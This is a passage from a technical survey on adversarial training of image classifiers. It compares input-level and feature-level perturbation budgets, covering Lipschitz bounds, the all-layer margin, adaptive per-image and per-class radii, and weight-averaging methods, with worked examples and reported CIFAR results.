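A layer with a Lipschitz constant of 3 can at most triple the distance between two inputs, and a layer with a constant of 0.5 at least halves it. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, its constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest length the matrix can give a vector of length 1. ReLU, the usual nonlinear function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Its constant is 1, so it never increases a distance.

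The constant gives the amount of stretching only in the worst direction. A matrix that doubles one feature and halves another has a constant of 2, but a perturbation confined to the second feature shrinks by half. Attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they tend to find directions that the layers stretch, while random noise spreads over all directions.

The Lipschitz constant also covers every pair of inputs, however far apart, whereas an attack starts from one image and stays within its budget. A local Lipschitz constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) gives upper bounds on it for three networks, including AlexNet. For small perturbations, these bounds are far below those computed from singular values alone, but they rise towards the singular-value bounds as the perturbation grows. This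 is largely because a ReLU unit whose input is well below zero outputs zero with or without a small perturbation, but a larger perturbation can switch it on. Growth measured at an input budget of 2/255 may therefore understate the growth at 8/255.

Measurements in trained networks show that attacks grow unevenly with depth. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean images with altered copies and recorded the mean squared change per feature at each layer. They divided each layer's value by the previous layer's, so a ratio of 4 means the typical change in a feature doubled. They also estimated the ratios expected at each layer from random crops, flips and noise. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the expected ratios at one or more layers, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images.

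On average, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all ratios for an attacked image. Ten layers would give that figure if nine had a ratio of 1 and one had a ratio of 21. The typical change would then grow about 4.6 times in that one layer and stay the same size in the others. Part of the contrast with harmless changes may arise because the crops and flips alter pixels far more than an attack does, so the change is already larger when it enters the network. Yun and colleagues say the pattern depends on the setting.

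*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) also found that attacks accumulate. In an undefended network, the effect of an attack rose layer by layer, while the effect of Gaussian noise peaked at the third layer. The paper attributes the rise to ReLU layers and finds that convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the image, have the opposite effect. ReLU cannot enlarge a difference in absolute terms, so the rise must be relative to something else, such as the size of the features, which ReLU also reduces. Whether a perturbation has grown can therefore depend on whether its size is measured absolutely or relative to the features.

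Adversarial training at the input doesn't reduce the stretching uniformly. Kumari and colleagues estimated local constants for whole networks and for the parts after a given layer. They found that the whole network had a lower constant after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but they found no such pattern for the parts. They sampled random noise around each input instead of searching for the worst perturbation, so the true local constants may be much larger.

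### Why multiplying worst cases overstates the growth

It would be convenient to calculate how far an input perturbation can move each layer's features and use that as the budget. The standard calculation multiplies the constants of the layers, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, sets out. For a network whose weight matrices are $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and whose nonlinear functions have a constant of at most 1, it gives

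$$L(f) \le \|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_L\|_2$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $W$. The bound is always valid, but it can be extremely loose.

Suppose a layer maps $(a,b)$ to $(a+b,\,a-b)$, and we measure perturbations by their largest absolute coordinate, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If $a$ and $b$ are each at most $\varepsilon$ in size, each output is at most $2\varepsilon$ in size. The perturbation $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ reaches this limit because it becomes $(2\varepsilon,0)$, so the layer's constant in this norm is 2. Multiplying the constants of ten such layers in a row gives a bound of $2^{10}\varepsilon = 1{,}024\,\varepsilon$.

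But two of these layers together do something much simpler:

$$(a,b)\;\to\;(a+b,\;a-b)\;\to\;(2a,\;2b)$$

Each pair of layers doubles the perturbation, so ten layers multiply it by $2^5$. The true maximum is therefore $32\,\varepsilon$, and the bound is 32 times too large. The perturbation $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ becomes $(2\varepsilon,0)$ after one layer and $(2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$ after two, so its largest coordinate doesn't grow in the second layer. The second layer would double the largest coordinate if it received $(2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$, but the first layer cannot produce that vector from an input within the budget.

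The product's accuracy also depends on the norm. In the $\ell_2$ norm this layer stretches every direction by exactly $\sqrt2$, so the product, $(\sqrt2)^{10} = 32$, is correct. The $\ell_2$ product becomes loose when a layer stretches some directions more than others, as trained layers do.

Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap in small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, they could closely estimate the true Lipschitz constant by searching a fine grid for the steepest point. They also tested a tighter bound, SeqLip, which accounts for how neighbouring layers interact.

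| Layers | Product of layer constants | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, the product was more than 1,100 times the value found by grid search, and even SeqLip's estimate was 144 times that value. The product is exact only if each layer stretches its output most in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend to differ. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if the directions were random, and each layer stretched one direction far more than the others, each ReLU would reduce the true constant by a factor of about $\pi$ relative to the product. Five layers with four ReLUs between them would then have a constant about 100 times smaller than the product.

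For large networks, nobody knows how loose the bounds are. The product for AlexNet was 36 million and SeqLip gave 5.5 million, but neither can be checked by grid search, which is impossible with that many inputs. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so there is probably no efficient general method.

Budgets set this way become too large in deeper layers. In the ten-layer example, the product would give the last layer an input budget of $512\,\varepsilon$, although a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ at the network's input can't exceed $32\,\varepsilon$ when it reaches that layer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedProphet*, prove that upper bounds passed from module to module are enough for robustness, but find such large budgets unnecessary in practice.

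Perturbing several layers at once adds further growth. Park and Lee show that for small perturbations the total change at the last hidden layer is approximately

$$\sum_{k} J_k(x)\,\delta_k$$

where $\delta_k$ is the perturbation added at layer $k$ and the matrix $J_k$ describes how the layers after it transform small changes. In the ten-layer example this sum is exact. If an attack can add a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ before every layer, the final change can reach $124\,\varepsilon$, compared with $32\,\varepsilon$ for the input perturbation alone. The right budget at one layer therefore also depends on what the attack adds elsewhere.

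### Feature changes that no image can cause

Even an exact maximum doesn't settle the budget, because the reachable perturbations rarely fill a box or a ball. The same layer shows this after a single step. If $|a|$ and $|b|$ are at most $\varepsilon$, the input perturbations fill a square with an area of $4\varepsilon^2$. Call the outputs $u = a+b$ and $v = a-b$. Then

$$|u|+|v| = 2\max(|a|,|b|) \le 2\varepsilon$$

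so the reachable perturbations form a diamond with corners at $(\pm2\varepsilon,0)$ and $(0,\pm2\varepsilon)$. Its area is $8\varepsilon^2$. The smallest box that contains it allows $u$ and $v$ to range from $-2\varepsilon$ to $2\varepsilon$ independently, which gives an area of $16\varepsilon^2$. Half of the box is unreachable. To produce $(2\varepsilon,2\varepsilon)$, for instance, the input would have to change by $(2\varepsilon,0)$, twice the allowed amount.

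No other size of box solves the problem. A box with budget $\varepsilon$ contains only reachable perturbations but leaves out half of them. A box with budget $1.5\,\varepsilon$ leaves out an eighth of them, and 22% of its area is unreachable.

A one-step sign attack makes this worse because it moves every feature by the full budget, so it always lands on a corner of the box unless a gradient is zero. With a budget of $2\varepsilon$, all four corners are unreachable, and each is twice as far out as the farthest reachable perturbation in the same direction.

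The unreachable share can grow quickly with the number of features. If a layer treats ten separate pairs of features in this way, reachable perturbations fill only $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%, of the enclosing box. Many early layers also have more outputs than inputs. A layer with 64 channels at full resolution turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 features. The changes that images can cause then lie on a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions, which has no volume in the larger space. Features taken after a ReLU are restricted further, because no image can make them negative.

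The size of a feature change alone is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. If the next layer uses only $u+v$, adding $t$ to $u$ and subtracting it from $v$ has no effect, however large $t$ is, but another perturbation of the same size can change the predicted label.

Kumari and colleagues tested adversarial training at the input by attacking the features at each layer, with budgets set as in their own training method. The part of the network after the attacked layer was less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an input attack. Accuracy generally fell with depth, then recovered somewhat near the output.

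This weakness matters to an attacker who can change only the image if some image can produce the harmful features. Kumari and colleagues therefore built an attack with two steps, which it repeats. It finds a feature perturbation $\delta_l$ that changes the label, and then looks for an image change $\mu$ that reproduces it as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\mu}\;\big|\,h_l(x+\mu)-\big(h_l(x)+\delta_l\big)\big|$$

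The results were close to those of ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 47.46% under this attack and 47.41% under PGD-10. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 22.87% and 23.01%. The difference was larger on MNIST, where robust accuracy was 90.78% under this attack and 92.52% under 100 steps of PGD. The figures for this attack come from the layer where it was most effective on each dataset, which was always one of the two nearest the image. The results are consistent with the idea that most of the extra weakness in deeper layers is unreachable, although the search may also have missed matching images that exist.

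Training a network to withstand unreachable perturbations may still improve its accuracy on new images, but it may have to give up accuracy on clean images to withstand them.

### Rescaling the features

A fixed feature budget has another weakness, which exists even when the network has a single feature. For any positive number $c$, ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. One can therefore change the weights and constants of two neighbouring layers as follows:

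$$W_l \to cW_l,\qquad b_l \to c\,b_l,\qquad W_{l+1}\to \tfrac{1}{c}W_{l+1}$$

If layer $l$ multiplies its output features by $c$ and the next layer divides them by $c$, the network still computes the same function, so its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy against input attacks don't change. But a perturbation of fixed size added to the scaled features now has the same effect as one $1/c$ as large in the original network.

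Suppose a feature has the value 2 and its budget is 0.5, or 25% of its size. With $c = 100$, the feature becomes 200, and the same budget is only 0.25% of its size. Making the features larger thus reduces the loss on perturbed features without making the network more robust to altered images. Any growth in the features relative to the budget helps, so gradient descent doesn't have to find this exact transformation. Goodfellow and colleagues observed very large activations when they perturbed hidden layers, which fits this explanation.

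Rescaling doesn't weaken an input budget, because a first layer that multiplies the image by 100 also multiplies the perturbation by 100. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages rescaling but doesn't rule it out. Normalising the features doesn't rule it out either, because layers that do this usually multiply the features by a learned factor afterwards, and training can increase that factor.

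A relative budget removes the incentive to scale up the features. If the features grow by a factor $c$, Kumari and colleagues' budget grows by the same factor, because it follows the measured change in the features, while Park and Lee's stays at 8/255. A relative budget still leaves the shape of the reachable set unknown, and someone has to choose the proportion.

### When the budget is too large or too small

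Suppose a layer has one feature, which equals $+1$ for every cat and $-1$ for every dog, and the rest of the network has to tell the two apart. Cats and dogs are equally common. An attack within the input budget can move the feature by at most 0.8, and training perturbs only the feature.

With a feature budget of 0.3, the later layers must label feature values between 0.7 and 1.3 as cats and values between $-1.3$ and $-0.7$ as dogs. A decision threshold at 0.6 satisfies this requirement. But an attack on the image can lower a cat's feature to 0.2, and the network then labels it a dog. Training would not have revealed this problem because it never applied changes to the later layers' input as large as those that the earlier layers pass on.

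This failure is less severe if the method also attacks the input in the same training pass, because the later layers then train on the changes that attack causes. A small feature budget adds little to those changes. The failure is more serious in methods that train later modules on perturbed features alone.

With a budget of 0.9, the threshold has to lie between $-0.1$ and 0.1, and any threshold in that range withstands every change that an image attack can cause.

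At 1.2 the two ranges overlap. Cats cover $-0.2$ to 2.2 and dogs cover $-2.2$ to 0.2, so at zero the network would have to answer both "cat" and "dog". If it gives a cat probability $p$ there, the average worst-case loss is at least

$$\tfrac12\big(-\log p-\log(1-p)\big)\;\ge\;\log 2\approx 0.69$$

This is the loss of a network that assigns 50% to each animal for every image. With the same features and budget, training cannot reduce the loss further. A threshold at zero would still label all clean images correctly, but its training loss would no longer be lower than that of a constant output of 50%.

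At a budget of 2 or more, the dogs' range includes the clean feature value of the cats, and vice versa. A network that minimises the worst-case loss must then assign 50% to each animal even on clean images, so clean accuracy falls to chance. The ranges begin to overlap when the budget reaches half the distance between the classes, but minimising the worst-case loss rules out above-chance clean accuracy only when the budget reaches the full distance.

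Yang and colleagues make the same kind of argument about pixels, that a robust and accurate classifier exists if the budget is less than half the distance between classes. One can measure that distance once for pixels, but the distance between classes in feature space changes whenever the earlier layers do.

Suitable budgets in this example lie between 0.8 and 1. Doubling the features changes the range to 1.6 to 2. If image attacks could move the feature by more than 1, no budget would work, and training would first have to change the earlier layers. Attacks often move features too far in undefended networks. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) found that attacked images moved further from their own class with depth and lay among the features of wrong classes in deep layers. A budget large enough to cover those changes would therefore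 reach other classes. This is a reason to start, as Kumari and colleagues do, from a network that has already had adversarial training.

Unreachable perturbations can make two classes overlap even when no attack on the images could confuse them. In the diamond example, suppose the clean features of one class are at $(0,0)$ and those of another are at $(3\varepsilon,3\varepsilon)$. The two diamonds of reachable perturbations don't touch, but the boxes around them overlap in a square where both coordinates lie between $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$. Training on the boxes therefore creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness that doesn't exist when only the images are perturbed.

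Tang and colleagues report that accuracy drops or training diverges when feature budgets are too large, and that robustness is weak when they are too small. Because perturbations grow unevenly with depth, using the same budget at every layer may cause both problems in the same network.

### The all-layer margin

Although unreachable perturbations have the drawbacks described above, *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to perturb every layer, including with changes that no image could cause. The argument concerns generalisation from training examples to new ones.

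For a linear classifier, a large margin on the training examples implies low error on new ones. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct label and the highest other score, relative to the size of the weights. Deep networks lack an equally simple rule, because older bounds for them contain a product over layers that grows exponentially with depth. Wei and Ma replace the margin at the output with one that covers all $k$ layers. With $h_0 = x$, they perturb every layer in turn:

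$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|_2$$

The all-layer margin is the smallest combined perturbation that produces a wrong label:

$$m_F(x,y)=\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\delta_i\|_2^2}\quad\text{such that the predicted label is not } y$$

Perturbations of length 3 at one layer and 4 at another have a combined length of 5. For a linear classifier and inputs of length 1, the definition reduces to the ordinary margin.

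Their main theorem says that if a network labels all $n$ training examples correctly, then with high probability

$$\text{test error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m_F(x_j,y_j)^2}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a small extra term. $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$, meaning how varied the functions are that it can represent. The complexities add instead of multiplying, so the factor grows in proportion to depth if they are all equal.

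Perturbing every layer at once turns the product into a sum. If two networks differ slightly at each layer, adding that difference to each layer of one network as a perturbation makes it compute the same features as the other at every layer, including any that lead to a wrong label. Their margins can therefore differ by no more than the combined size of these perturbations. If perturbations could enter only at the input or the output, the differences in between would pass through the later layers, and each layer could enlarge them further.

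The theorem extends to robust accuracy. An image's margin is then the smallest all-layer margin among its altered versions within the input budget, and the network must label every such version of every training image correctly. The CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues examined labeled only about 93% of training images correctly under their attack. The other images have a margin of zero, which makes the bound infinite.

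The theorem doesn't give separate budgets for the layers. It rewards a larger combined margin and leaves open how the perturbation should divide among them. Wei and Ma do derive an approximate link between a layer's sensitivity and the margin:

$$m_F(x,y)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_{i-1}\kappa_i)^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the output margin, $s_{i-1}$ the length of the features entering layer $i$, and $\kappa_i$ the most that the layers after $i$ stretch a small change. Layers with a large $s_{i-1}\kappa_i$ reduce the margin most. This identifies where a perturbation would do the most damage, but not which perturbations an image can cause there.

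The bound also doesn't show when perturbations become too large for training. It applies to a network that has already fitted its examples, so it doesn't include the accuracy lost in training against an excessive budget. Because of its hidden constants, it also can't be used to calculate which perturbation size would give the lowest test error.

Accordingly, Wei and Ma's training method has no budget for each layer. It looks for perturbations that maximise

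$$\mathcal L\big(F(x,\delta),y\big)-\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$$

with one penalty weight $\lambda$ for all layers. Each layer's perturbation grows with the gradient of the loss there, so more sensitive layers receive larger ones. In the experiments without input attacks, the method took a single gradient step of size 0.01 from zero. The penalty has no effect on that step, because its gradient at zero is zero, so the step size and the gradients alone set the perturbations.

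In training, Wei and Ma multiply each layer's perturbation by the length of that layer's features, so rescaling a layer brings no advantage. Their definition of the margin instead uses the length of the previous layer's features. With this definition, enlarging one layer's features by a factor of $c$ weakens the perturbation at that layer and strengthens the one at the next layer by the same factor.

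On CIFAR-10, adding these perturbations to PGD training raised robust accuracy from 54.5% to 57.6% for a WideResNet with 28 layers, and from 51.3% to 54.1% for one with 16. The test used 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts at a budget of 8/255. In training without input attacks, the perturbations lowered the larger network's clean error from 3.8% to 3.0%, so features can change at many layers during training without reducing clean accuracy. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results on the validation images. The experiments also compared perturbing many layers with perturbing none, so they cannot show whether separate budgets would have done better than a common step size.

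## The case for one budget at the input

The case for a single input budget starts from the fact that an attacker who can change only the image can affect the inner layers only through the image. A threat model specifies what an attacker can do, such as "change each colour value by at most eight levels", and two laboratories can test different networks against that same threat. A limit of 0.5 on the features after the sixth layer doesn't limit anything this attacker directly controls. Because features have no fixed scale, it also doesn't describe the same threat for two networks.

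Researchers who perturb features in training accept robustness to attacks within an input budget as the final test. Wei and Ma perturbed every layer, but they measured robust accuracy with attacks on the image at a budget of 8/255. On this view, a feature budget is at best a way to train the model, and it has to give better results than training directly on input attacks.

An $\ell_\infty$ limit on pixels is still a simplification. A small rotation, for example, can change many pixels by far more than eight levels without changing what the picture shows. But a rotation is also a change to the input, so covering it calls for another limit on the input rather than on features.

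### Training every layer through the input

When PGD finds an input perturbation $\delta$, the layers after layer $l$ receive $h_l(x+\delta)$ instead of $h_l(x)$, so they train only on feature changes that an input perturbation can produce. These changes also have the right size, even if training rescales the features, and nobody has to calculate that size from the layers' Lipschitz constants.

This argument is limited because the layers train only on the perturbations that the attack finds, and inner layers of robust models remain vulnerable to direct changes to their features. Defenders of the input budget can reply that a stronger input attack would expose any weakness that an attacker can exploit through the image.

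A single budget is also easy to tune. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, charted the trade-off between accuracy and robustness with eight training runs, one at each budget from 1/255 to 8/255. Choosing among five budgets for each of ten layers would allow $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, combinations.

To improve on this curve while keeping the perturbation at the input, some researchers give each image or class its own training budget. Others change the loss or the way the network's weights are updated.

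### A radius for each image

Balaji and colleagues argued that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some images and too small for others. They showed a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that can be changed into something like a deer within that budget. Training the network to classify all the versions within the budget as a bird would make it misclassify similar pictures of deer. Other images still clearly show their own class after a change of 16/255.

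Their method stores a radius $\varepsilon_i$ for every training image and updates it once per epoch:

$$\hat\varepsilon_i=\begin{cases}\varepsilon_i+\gamma & \text{if the network withstands PGD at } \varepsilon_i+\gamma\\ \varepsilon_i & \text{if it fails there but withstands PGD at } \varepsilon_i\\ \varepsilon_i-\gamma & \text{if it fails at both}\end{cases}$$

$$\varepsilon_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_i+\beta\,\hat\varepsilon_i$$

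On the CIFAR datasets $\gamma$ was 1.9 pixel levels and $\beta$ was 0.1, so a radius could change by at most 0.19 levels per epoch. For example, if an image has a radius of 8 and the network still labels it correctly after an attack of size 9.9, the radius rises to 8.19. If the network fails at 9.9 but not at 8, the radius stays the same, and if it fails at both, the radius falls to 7.81. Images that the network misclassifies even without an attack enter the loss unaltered.

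An untrained network fails on most images, which would make every budget shrink at once. Balaji and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up of five or ten epochs in which every image had a budget of 8/255. The average budget later settled at about 11/255, so a smaller average budget does not explain the gain in clean accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255, both in percent. ResNet-18 is a common 18-layer image classifier.

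| Dataset and network | Fixed budget of 8/255 | Adaptive, with warm-up | Adaptive, no warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2 / 42.4 | 87.3 / 41.2 | 89.6 / 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 86.9 / 44.8 | 90.7 / 46.5 | 92.6 / 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1 / 19.9 | 63.9 / 17.1 | 68.3 / 13.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 59.6 / 25.5 | 68.8 / 24.4 | 75.5 / 13.7 |

Both adaptive versions lay above the curve for fixed budgets. With warm-up, the larger network on CIFAR-10 improved in both clean and robust accuracy (another table in the paper gives its clean accuracy as 91.3%). In the other three cases, clean accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points and robust accuracy fell by 1 to 3.

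These tests predate AutoAttack, although an attack with 1,000 steps is a far harder test than one with ten. Balaji and colleagues ran the same tests on mixup training, which blends pairs of images. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, mixup's robust accuracy fell from 45.0% under PGD-10 to 36.4% under 1,000 steps, while that of their own method fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%. However, under an attack transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, their method was less accurate than the fixed budget, at 58.2% compared with 62.8%.

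The explanation is less certain than the measurements. The deer that Balaji and colleagues found near the bird is an altered picture, not an image from the dataset. The distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured imply that a classifier exists that labels every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under any perturbation within a budget of 8/255. Shrinking the radius for difficult images may help because current networks learn such a classifier badly, even if no real deer lies that close to the bird.

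### Radii set by a network trained on clean images

Balaji and colleagues use the network in training to judge its own radii. Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All* (2022), objected that an adversarially trained network has already moved its decision boundary, so it is a poor judge of how far an altered image has strayed into another class. They add a second classifier, the calibration network, which takes the main network's features and trains only on clean images. After each attack it measures the overshoot

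$$s_i=\max_y p_y(x_i')-p_{y_i}(x_i')$$

where $p_y(x_i')$ is the probability that the calibration network gives to class $y$ for the altered image, after some smoothing, and $y_i$ is the correct class. The radius for the next epoch is

$$\varepsilon_i\leftarrow\min\Big\{\varepsilon,\ \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\varepsilon_i\Big\}$$

With a margin $\rho$ of 0.2, an overshoot of 0.4 halves the radius and an overshoot of 0.1 doubles it, up to the preset budget $\varepsilon$. This cap is the main difference from the rule of Balaji and colleagues, under which many radii grew beyond 8/255.

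A larger $\rho$ allows more overshoot, which generally raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. Yang and Xu therefore increased $\rho$ during training, from 0.05 to 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.3 at epoch 90. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.031, clean accuracy rose from 84.7% for standard adversarial training to 88.3%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.7% to 44.3%. Adding the adaptive radii to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6% and robust accuracy from 49.2% to 49.8%. On SVHN, the same addition raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points.

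Raising the cap to $1.25\,\varepsilon$ increased robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 51.7%. It reduced clean accuracy from 88.3% to 86.9%, which is still more than two points above standard adversarial training. Some images evidently benefit from a training radius larger than the test budget, as Balaji and colleagues had found.

Yang and Xu also offer a theoretical account, in which two classes are normally distributed with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier is $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu)$, which gives noisy features less weight. They derive that adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget leads to $\mathrm{sign}(x^\top\mu)$, which ignores the differences in noise. If $\mu=(1,1)$ and the two features have variances of 1 and 9, clean accuracy falls from 85% to 74%. But the budget does not appear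 in the robust solution as they state it, so the result can't explain why clean accuracy falls gradually as the budget grows, or be used to choose a radius for each image.

### A budget for each class

Classes can also have separate training budgets. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to correct for unbalanced data, in which a few classes supply most of the examples. A network trained on such data tends to favour the common classes. Training with larger perturbations on a rare class pushes the decision boundary away from it.

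Their theory concerns a linear classifier, $\mathrm{sign}(\langle w,x\rangle+b)$, and two classes, with class $+1$ being $K$ times as common as class $-1$. Each feature is normally distributed around its class mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. Robust features have means of $\pm\mu_1$, and fragile ones have means of $\pm\mu_2$, which are closer to zero. The test budget lies between $\mu_2$ and $\mu_1$, so an attacker can flip the sign of a fragile feature's mean but not a robust one's.

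The weights have an $\ell_2$ length of 1, and none is negative. If $A=\langle w,\theta\rangle/\|w\|_1$ is the average of the feature means $\theta$, weighted by $w$, an attack with budget $\varepsilon_y$ reduces the mean score in favour of the correct class $y$ to $\|w\|_1(A-\varepsilon_y)$ when $b=0$. Shifting $b$ then trades errors on one class for errors on the other. The two effects cancel at $b=0$ if

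$$K\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|w\|_1^2(A-\varepsilon_{+})^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|w\|_1^2(A-\varepsilon_{-})^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Solving for the rare class's budget gives the formula in the theorem:

$$\varepsilon_{-}=A-\sqrt{(A-\varepsilon_{+})^2-\frac{2\sigma^2\log K}{\|w\|_1^2}}$$

The common class's budget has to lie in the interval

$$\mu_2<\varepsilon_{+}<A-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}}{\|w\|_1}$$

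Above the lower limit, training shifts weight from fragile features to robust ones. Below the upper limit, the quantity under the square root is positive, so a matching budget for the rare class exists.

Suppose $A=1$, $\mu_2=0.4$, $\sigma/\|w\|_1=0.1$ and $K=50$. The interval then runs from 0.4 to 0.72. If the common class has a budget of 0.5, the rare class needs 0.586. With these budgets the classifier has no bias towards either class, and its error rates on the two classes are equal under the same attack. The interval narrows as noise or imbalance grows, and it closes if they become large enough.

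Nobody knows $A$ or $\sigma$ for photographs, so the practical method keeps only the dependence on $\sqrt{\log K}$:

$$\varepsilon_y=(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon+\alpha\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'}P(y')\sqrt{\log K_{y'}}}$$

Here $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by that of class $y$, $P(y')$ is the share of examples in class $y'$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the budgets differ. Their average over the training examples is always $\varepsilon$. For ten classes whose sizes fall by a constant factor from 50 to 1, with $\alpha=0.3$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the largest class gets a budget of 5.6/255 and the smallest about 12.9/255. The method also raises all budgets gradually from zero at the start of training.

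Zhang, Guo and colleagues added this method to six existing forms of adversarial training and tested every class at 8/255. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 50, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.1 to 2.9 points. With plain adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 27.5% and clean accuracy from 58.3% to 61.6%. With the best of the six, whose loss already corrects for class frequency, robust accuracy rose from 34.6% to 37.5% and clean accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6%. These gains include the effect of the gradual start. As $\alpha$ increased, robust accuracy first rose and then fell.

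### Separate networks for clean and attacked images

The budget can also stay at 8/255 for every image while the training procedure changes. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train two networks of the same architecture in parallel. One learns from clean images and the other from attacked ones, each with its own learning rate and other settings. A third set of weights follows a running average of the two:

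$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\,\big(m\,\theta_{\mathrm{adv}}+(1-m)\,\theta_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)$$

where $m$ sets the balance between them. For the first 75 of 120 epochs on CIFAR, the two networks train independently. After that, the program periodically copies $\theta_g$ back into both, which keeps them from drifting so far apart that their average no longer works. Only the averaged network remains at the end, so classifying an image costs no more than before.

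Wang, Mo and colleagues prove that reducing the error of the separate networks tightens a bound on the error of the averaged network. The proof assumes convex losses, which deep networks don't have, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 89.1% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.4% to 46.1%. With WideResNet-32-10, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.0% and robust accuracy from 46.1% to 52.9%. The gains were smaller on ImageNet at 4/255, where a ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy from 35.0% to 35.9%.

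Averaging weights during training is itself a known way to improve generalisation, so a comparison with plain adversarial training doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the two tasks.

The same framework can handle more than one kind of input attack. One version trained one network on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the other on $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 128/255, again with WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10. It reached 53.3% robust accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ version of AutoAttack and 68.1% under the $\ell_2$ version, compared with 46.1% and 54.0% for plain $\ell_\infty$ training. This version covered the wider threat model by adding a second budget at the input, with no budget inside the network.

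### When the two gradients conflict

Training one network on both clean and adversarial images can fail because the two losses require opposing changes to its weights. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_r$ that of the robust loss. A small step in the direction $-(g_c+g_r)$ changes the clean loss in proportion to $-(\|g_c\|^2+g_c\cdot g_r)$. The step therefore raises the clean loss if $g_c\cdot g_r < -\|g_c\|^2$.

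With $g_c=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(-2,1)$, the sum is $(-1,1)$, and a step against it reduces the robust loss but increases the clean loss. A conflict-aware update can remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_c'=g_c-\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r=(0.2,\,0.4),\qquad g_r'=g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c=(0,\,1)$$

The sum is now $(0.2,1.4)$, and a small enough step against it reduces both losses. This removes a conflict at one step but doesn't guarantee that the final network will be better on new images.

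In ResNet-18 tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues, averaging the two losses gave 87.3% clean accuracy and 40.1% robust accuracy. Adaptive Gradient Reconstruction, which uses the clean loss to stabilise adversarial training, reached 85.2% and 44.4%. The two-network method scored higher than either on both measures.

### Smaller perturbations near the decision boundary

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) began with an experiment on training images near the decision boundary. Using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they selected those that the network labelled correctly but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255. Reducing the training perturbations of these images to 0.8/255 or to zero barely changed the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. When they instead reduced the perturbations of all the other images, the network became much less robust.

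Their method accordingly uses a fixed, reduced perturbation for images near the boundary and the full budget for the rest. It also adds a term to the loss. The program makes two versions of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two versions and $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ the attacked ones, the term penalises the difference between

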